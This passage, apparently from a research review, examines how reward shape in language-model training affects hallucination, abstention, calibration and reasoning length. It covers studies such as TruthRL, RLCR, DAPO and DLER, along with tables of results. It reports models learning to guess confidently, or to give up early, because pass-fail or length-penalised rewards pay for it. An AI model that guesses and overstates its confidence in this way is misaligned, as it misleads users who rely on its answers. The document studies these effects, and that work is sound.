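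Better incentives also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), limits on what models can learn and flaws in their data guarantee some hallucination, which scoring then amplifies. Kalai and colleagues likewise trace the start of hallucination to early training, before anyone grades the model. A model can still avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, but only if it can tell when it doesn't know.

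The open-rubric experiment suggests that models often can't judge how likely their answers are to be right. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, even though they were told the stakes. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. Telling a model that it needs 75% confidence helps little if it is highly confident in answers that are right half the time.

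No single penalty for wrong answers is correct. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no place for "I would guess…", which may be the most useful reply.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

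Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) put the penalty into the training reward in *TruthRL*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1, so a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. In the comparison runs, abstaining also earned −1, which under GRPO is equivalent to the ordinary pass-fail reward. They trained two models on factual questions from one benchmark and tested them on that benchmark and three others, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives average percentages.

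| Model | Right, pass-fail | Right, three-level | Wrong, pass-fail | Wrong, three-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 52.2 | 44.4 | 47.7 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 36.7 | 31.0 | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 47.9 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 28.6 | 18.6 | 70.6 | 12.9 |

Pass-fail training nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without documents, both models abstained on about 15% of questions before training and less than 1% afterwards. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the pass-fail model was wrong nearly every time, while the three-level model abstained on 84.5%. This fits the idea that a model that learns to guess on questions it can sometimes answer will also guess on those it can't.

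The three-level reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with pass-fail training, but it removed three to eight wrong answers for every right answer lost. For Llama with documents, the pass-fail model is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 27% of the benefit from a right one.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents on the original benchmark.

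| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the bar rose, as the derivation predicts. It lost few right answers between the first row and the second. Between the second and the third, it lost 6.1 points of right answers and avoided 3.6 points of wrong ones, which is a net loss if both count equally and a net gain if a wrong answer counts three times as much. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, a measure that itself gives abstaining 0.

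They also tried giving full reward for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Adding this rule to the pass-fail reward cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%, but adding it to the three-level reward brought no improvement. They attribute this to the list of unknown questions going out of date as the model learns.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

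A fixed penalty builds one confidence threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, next to every answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q².

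If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

If a model gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.20 on average by claiming certainty, 0.35 by stating 50% confidence, and 0.36 by stating 60%. If it instead gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right, it can earn at most 0.09 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

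The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier penalty in the combined reward with a logarithmic one, another standard way to grade forecasts, would bring the problem back. At 50% confidence, an honest answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer.

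RLCR does not stop the model from guessing, because the expected reward for a guess, p², is never negative. But the model gives a confidence estimate with each answer, so whoever uses the answer can apply their own threshold.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that were missing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and separately on mathematics problems. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

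| Training and test | Accuracy, pass-fail | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, pass-fail | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of problem | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the pass-fail model had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model would have if it were right 63% of the time and always reported 100% confidence. RLCR largely corrected this with little or no loss of accuracy. One variant, which was first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty, did lose accuracy. After mathematics training, it scored only 43.8% on the five other tests, possibly because the imitation stage made it forget other skills.

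The gain came mainly from the reward. Asking the pass-fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second model to judge the pass-fail model's answers reduced the error to 0.07, and on mathematics this judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. But this approach requires running two large models, and it was usually less reliable than RLCR on unfamiliar tests. The RLCR model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and the confidences it gave to contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 100%.

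TruthRL and RLCR lead to different conclusions about accuracy because models trained with TruthRL withhold doubtful answers, including the ones that would have been right, while models trained with RLCR still give them.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests how models handle factual questions they can't answer. The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

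wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted),

so it covers only the questions a model failed to get right. At the start of November 2026 the two lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model can easily achieve a low rate by refusing to answer. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. A useful comparison therefore has to include accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, which implies that 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% were wrong. Claude is therefore the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one, and Gemini is better if the penalty is larger.

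A new model can make fewer wrong guesses without giving fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate of wrong guesses had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model may simply know more. Neither figure is strictly comparable with the November rates, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October.

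These rates don't show which training reward caused the differences. Instructions, examples of refusals and other parts of training can also make a model abstain, and some wrong answers come from mistaken beliefs, so the model would give them even under a heavy penalty.

### Paying for one success in several attempts

A reward can also cover several attempts together. Pass@k training pays 1 if at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward is

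1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, a small increase in the log odds of success raises its chance of at least one success in k attempts at the rate k·p·(1 − p)^k. This rate is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). With eight attempts, the incentive to improve is therefore strongest on problems that the model solves 11% of the time, compared with 50% under an ordinary pass-fail reward. It is about 22 times weaker than this peak on problems that the model solves half the time, because eight attempts at these almost always include a success anyway.

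This reward also favours variety. Suppose one method always solves the same 60% of problems, and another has an independent 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first does better on a single attempt, but over eight attempts it still solves 60%, while the second solves 94%.

Varied attempts are useful if a verifier can pick out the successful one, as in programming. Without a verifier, giving credit for a single success can reward scattered guesses. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 90% of the time.

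Ordinary pass-fail training tends to reduce variety because mid-sized groups often miss rare correct solutions. Plyusov and colleagues counter this by multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − share of successes)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its usual weight, and a group with seven successes keeps 35%. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics tests after training with groups of eight.

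| Training | One attempt | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with Plyusov and colleagues' weights | 38.6% | 70.3% |

The weights brought pass@256 back to about its level before training and slightly improved results on single attempts. A lower learning rate alone recovered most of the loss, so smaller updates may account for much of the benefit on mathematics. On three tests unlike the training problems, the weights raised pass@256 from 55.9% to 63.3%, while the lower learning rate raised it to 57.9%.

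Pass@256 partly measures luck. Two of the mathematics tests use competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. But lucky guesses can't explain the whole decline. Early in training, GRPO also lowered the chance of success over many attempts in a maze task where only one long sequence of moves counted as correct. Training can therefore make a model less likely to find a problem's only solution, as well as alternative ones.

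### Guessing compared with gambling for a bonus

People in Campos-Mercade and colleagues' experiment gambled more when a bonus threshold was somewhat above their usual output. Guessing under a pass-fail reward is similar, since a wide miss forfeits no more of the bonus or reward than a narrow one. But those people also had piece-rate pay at stake, which they could lose by gambling. A model risks nothing by guessing under a pass-fail reward, and guessing raises its expected reward at any level of confidence. A penalty for wrong answers would give it something to lose.

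A person whose usual work falls short of a high passing mark can choose a long shot they have never tried. Ordinary pass-fail training often makes a model's attempts less varied, because it reinforces the solutions the model already finds most often. Pass@k training is closer to the human case because it rewards the best of several attempts, so a method with a lower average can score higher if its results vary more.

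## How reward shape changes the length of reasoning

The number of tokens a model uses is its closest equivalent to hours worked. An ordinary pass-fail reward does not depend on this number, but some models' answers have grown much longer under such a reward, and many developers now penalize token use to shorten them again.

Token counts rise with difficulty, at least on simple tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) gave two open models easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were the same 16 comparisons repeated at three settings of reasoning effort.

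Many reasoning tokens add little to accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait" and "hmm". Its answers to mathematics problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy. A model's output can also grow without its reasoning getting longer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), training without a length penalty made the visible answers grow quickly, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

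Long attempts often fail. On competition problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 245 reasoning steps in its right answers and 736 in its wrong ones (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *DLER*). About 70% of the model's reasoning went into failed attempts. Hard problems cause both long answers and errors, so the extra steps did not necessarily do harm.

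### Longer answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model was learning to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

A reward that ignores length can still lengthen reasoning if longer attempts succeed more often. Suppose a model checks its result in half of its attempts, and is right 60% of the time with a check and 40% without. Training then reinforces more attempts with a check than without one, so checks become more common and answers get longer. If longer attempts do no better, the reward doesn't favor them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final answers to questions about audio ended up writing almost no reasoning.

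Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that R1-Zero reflected on its own work more often than the model it started from, but that this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. The starting model wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning.

### A loss that favours long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues also offer a rival explanation for the growth in length, based on the loss, the formula that turns advantages into updates. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so each token's weight is the attempt's advantage divided by the attempt's length. The example below uses a group with two right answers and two wrong ones.

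| Attempt | Advantage | Weight per token, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | 1 | 2.0 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −2.0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | −0.5 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short one, so the theory predicts that wrong answers will tend to get longer. For the same reason, it predicts that right answers will tend to get shorter.

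To test it, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a pass-fail reward, using either GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by answer length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. Answers grew under both methods while the reward was rising, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. But under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers to test problems were much shorter than GRPO's. Because both divisions were removed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some separate support, since a related training method produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong attempts than when it used only right ones.

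It is less clear how much of R1-Zero's own growth this bias explains, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. Researchers who reproduced the growth with open software probably did train with the bias, since all five popular training programs that Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected divided by length.

Partial credit may spread the length bias to harder problems. When every attempt at a problem fails, a pass-fail reward produces no update, so it doesn't affect length. A graded reward gives the weaker failures negative advantages, and dividing by length then reduces the penalty per token most for the longest of them.

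### A price on tokens

Developers can penalize a model for using tokens, which has an effect similar to a worker's dislike of effort. Some do this unintentionally. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model adds up token by token, so longer answers tend to lose more reward.

With a deliberate price, it matters a great deal whether wrong answers pay it too. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple reward that charges only right answers:

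right: 1 − γL

wrong: 0,

where L is the length of the answer and γ is the price per token. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a reward that charges every answer, as part of an experiment on length:

y − L/L_max,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose L_max is 16,000 tokens, and a model can either write a wrong answer in 500 tokens or make a serious attempt in 12,000. If the length penalty applies to every answer, the short wrong answer scores −0.03. The long attempt scores 0.25 if it is right and −0.75 if it is wrong, so it does better on average only if its chance of success is above 72%. If the penalty applies only to right answers, the long attempt is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

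The same thing happens in a training update. The table gives GRPO advantages for a group of 16 attempts, half short and half long, in which one long attempt succeeds.

| Attempts | No price | Every answer pays | Only right answers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 short, all wrong | −0.26 each | 0.79 each | −0.26 each |
| 7 long and wrong | −0.26 each | −1.12 each | −0.26 each |
| 1 long and right | 3.87 | 1.53 | 3.87 |
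| Sum for the long attempts | 2.07 | −6.28 | 2.07 |

When a length penalty applies to every answer, training reinforces giving up quickly, even though only the long approach ever works. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, it has no effect in a group with a single correct answer, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which restores that answer to its full weight. The penalty then matters only if a group has several correct answers of different lengths.

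Reducing the per-token penalty doesn't help when every attempt fails. *EFRame* (2025) warns that the attempts' rewards then differ only by length, so training rewards wrong answers for being short. If four wrong answers have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, their normalized advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60 for any penalty above zero.

Penalties for running out of space can have a similar effect. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to an attempt that exceeds the maximum length, treating this as worse than a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a long attempt that either succeeds or runs out of space must succeed more than half the time to score better on average than a quick wrong answer. The same threshold applies to guessing when a wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0.

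### Hard limits and gradual penalties

A hard length limit keeps the reward pass-fail. In *SIRI* (2025), an answer earns 1 if it is correct and fits within L tokens, and 0 otherwise. Long failures score no worse than short ones, so a long attempt is worthwhile whenever it has some chance of finishing correctly within the limit. The disadvantage is that a correct answer just over the limit earns the same as one three times the limit. *SIRI* also notes that the method needs variety within a group of answers, including correct ones short enough to fit.

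*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes the penalty rise gradually near the limit. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and an answer of L tokens also receives

0 if L is at most 16,384

(16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480

−1 if L is above 20,480.

At 19,456 tokens the penalty is 0.75, so a right answer scores 0.25 and a wrong one scores −1.75. An attempt of that length needs a success rate above 37.5% to score better on average than a short wrong answer. There is no penalty below 16,384 tokens, so this affects only very long attempts.

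*DAPO* started from a version of GRPO that penalized every attempt that reached the length limit, and added its changes one at a time. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 after each addition.

| Addition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Ignore attempts that ran out of space | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Gradual length penalty | 41% |
| Give every token in a group equal weight | 42% |
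| Replace groups in which all attempts agree | 50% |

The first gain suggests that punishing unfinished attempts does harm, because some contain sound reasoning. The gradual penalty added another 3 points, but training already ignored unfinished attempts by then, so the table does not compare the penalty directly with a hard limit. Each gain may also depend on the order in which the changes were added. Weighting tokens equally removes the length bias described above. It added only a point of accuracy, but without it, training did too little to correct long answers full of repetition and gibberish.

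*DLER* comes closer to a direct comparison, and its results favour the hard limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 to answer within 4,000 tokens, with a reward of 0 for anything longer. At first, all 16 attempts at nearly half of the problems scored 0, mostly because the answers were too long. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy kept falling as answers shortened. It recovered fully after three changes: normalising rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and replacing groups in which every attempt got the same reward.

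With the improved method, none of several gradual penalties was clearly better than the hard limit. Each gave a different balance between accuracy and length, and the hard limit matched or beat the more complicated ones. The limit also made training faster, because generation could stop at 4,000 tokens. How the updates handle groups with no successes therefore seems to matter more than whether the penalty is sudden or gradual.

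A limit works this way only if it is tied to correctness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tried a pass-fail reward for length, separate from the one for correctness. Rewarding a model for staying under a limit did not reliably keep it there, but rewarding it for finishing within 100 tokens of a target did.

### Lower prices for harder problems

If hard problems need more reasoning, a single length penalty for all problems will be too high for some of them. Several methods therefore adjust the penalty to the model's success rate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which penalizes tokens more heavily on problems that the model usually solves. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty for a correct answer near the maximum length by the success rate of its group, so the only correct answer in a group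 of 16 receives a sixteenth of the penalty. Wrong answers always receive the full penalty. A long failure on a hard problem therefore still scores below a short one, and the reduction only partly removes the incentive to give up.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested a simpler scheme. They took the models already trained with the 4,000-token limit and trained them for another 150 steps, cutting the limit to 2,000 tokens on problems the model solved more than half the time. The table compares the results with Laser-DE, an earlier method that also adjusts its penalty to difficulty. Accuracy is averaged over five mathematics tests, including AIME.

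| Model and training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 68.0% | 7,747 | 55.4% | 13,241 |
| 7B, Laser-DE | 67.9% | 3,209 | 55.2% | 5,691 |
| 7B, fixed limit | 69.7% | 2,405 | 55.6% | 3,230 |
| 7B, limit by difficulty | 69.5% | 2,167 | 53.9% | 2,878 |
| 1.5B, before | 51.7% | 10,499 | 29.8% | 16,916 |
| 1.5B, Laser-DE | 54.6% | 4,882 | 30.6% | 8,194 |
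| 1.5B, fixed limit | 56.7% | 2,466 | 34.4% | 3,551 |
| 1.5B, limit by difficulty | 57.4% | 2,106 | 34.4% | 2,888 |

Most of the token savings came from the fixed limit. Adjusting the limit to difficulty saved another 10 to 15% of tokens with little change in average accuracy, but it also shortened answers to the harder problems. Answers shortened more on AIME than on MATH, the easiest of the five tests, by 11% versus 9% for the 7B model and 19% versus 10% for the 1.5B model. A model has to estimate how hard a new problem is, and a tendency to answer briefly, learned on easy problems, may carry over to hard ones. The extra training may also have shortened answers by itself, since no model was trained for another 150 steps with the fixed limit.

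*Think When You Need* (2025) had more success with this. Its adaptive reward made a 1.5B model's answers 30% shorter on average and improved accuracy on three of five tests. The model wrote less on an easier set of problems but still reasoned at length on AIME.

Harder problems should not always get more tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* found that length affects accuracy differently at different levels of difficulty, and that the results of training with rewards for short or long answers did not fit the usual assumption that harder problems need more. This is probably because extra reasoning is wasted on problems the model always solves or can't solve at any length, and helps most on those in between, where it can change the result.

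### Less reasoning on the hardest problems

Some models already cut their reasoning short on very hard problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini puzzles of increasing complexity. In most cases, the models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, but past a threshold they used fewer, even though they were well below their length limits. The paper calls this a limit on how far their reasoning can scale.

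In a published reply, Alex Lawsen objected that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that other puzzles required lists of moves too long for the models to write out. Stopping early would be sensible on the unsolvable puzzles, and it could be on the long ones too if a model correctly predicts that it won't have room to finish.

Newer models show a weaker version of the pattern on hard mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted problems into four difficulty levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average length of failed attempts fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often per 1,000 tokens, which suggests they abandoned each approach sooner.

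Counting only failed attempts exaggerates the drop, because failures on easy problems are often unusually long, while nearly every attempt on the hardest problems fails. Over all attempts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell by 13% rather than 31%, from 62,800 tokens on the easiest problems to 54,800 on the hardest. Kimi K2.6's average rose from 59,200 to 64,100.

Neither study varied the reward in training, so their results don't establish whether the reward caused the models to stop early. A worker who gives up saves effort, but a pass-fail reward with no penalty for token use gives a model no direct incentive to stop early, because a short failure earns no more than a long one.

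### Length under pass-fail and graded rewards

We found no experiment that changes only the shape of the reward and measures the length of reasoning. The closest is by Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler. The pass-fail reward depended on whether the model's profit beat that of an earlier recorded run from the same starting point, and the graded reward was the profit itself.

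Under the graded reward, the model's output rose from 4,181 to 10,506 tokens per call, and the share of runs it completed fell from 100% to 50%. A run that ended in a technical failure, such as exceeding the length limit, received a reward of about −65, in thousands of dollars. If one of four runs failed and the other three lost 20 each, RLOO would give each of those three an advantage of 15. Training therefore reinforced mediocre, long-winded runs only because another run had crashed. A pass-fail reward would have given all four runs 0 and left the model unchanged.

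From the same starting points, the model completed 94 to 100% of its runs with the pass-fail reward, but its completion rate fell to 69% with the graded reward. However, Bansal and colleagues also used a different update rule for each reward, and the longest outputs came after training with the graded reward had moved on to other starting points. The extreme score for a crash may matter more than the grading, since a smaller penalty would have given the runs that didn't crash a smaller advantage.

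Answers were also longer under a graded reward in the audio study. Reasoning almost disappeared when the reward depended only on the final result, but it grew out of control when a rubric also scored the reasoning and there was no length penalty. With a length penalty, it stayed stable. The rubric changed what the reward measured as well as its shape, so the difference may come from rewarding reasoning at all rather than from the graded scale.

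A graded reward can also lower accuracy while barely changing the length of reasoning. Singh and colleagues gave step rewards either a low or a high weight. Average length differed by less than 1%, but accuracy under the high weight fell from 25% to 12%.

Penalizing length is riskier with a graded reward, because the penalty can reverse small differences in score. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, a right answer of 5,000 tokens still earns 0.95 under a pass-fail reward, far more than any wrong one. But if a 5,000-token answer has a quality score of 0.74 and a 500-token answer has 0.71, the penalty reduces them to 0.69 and 0.705, so the worse answer gets the higher reward. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) avoids this by using quality alone to choose which answers to reinforce. Shorter answers earn a bonus only if their quality is above the group's average.
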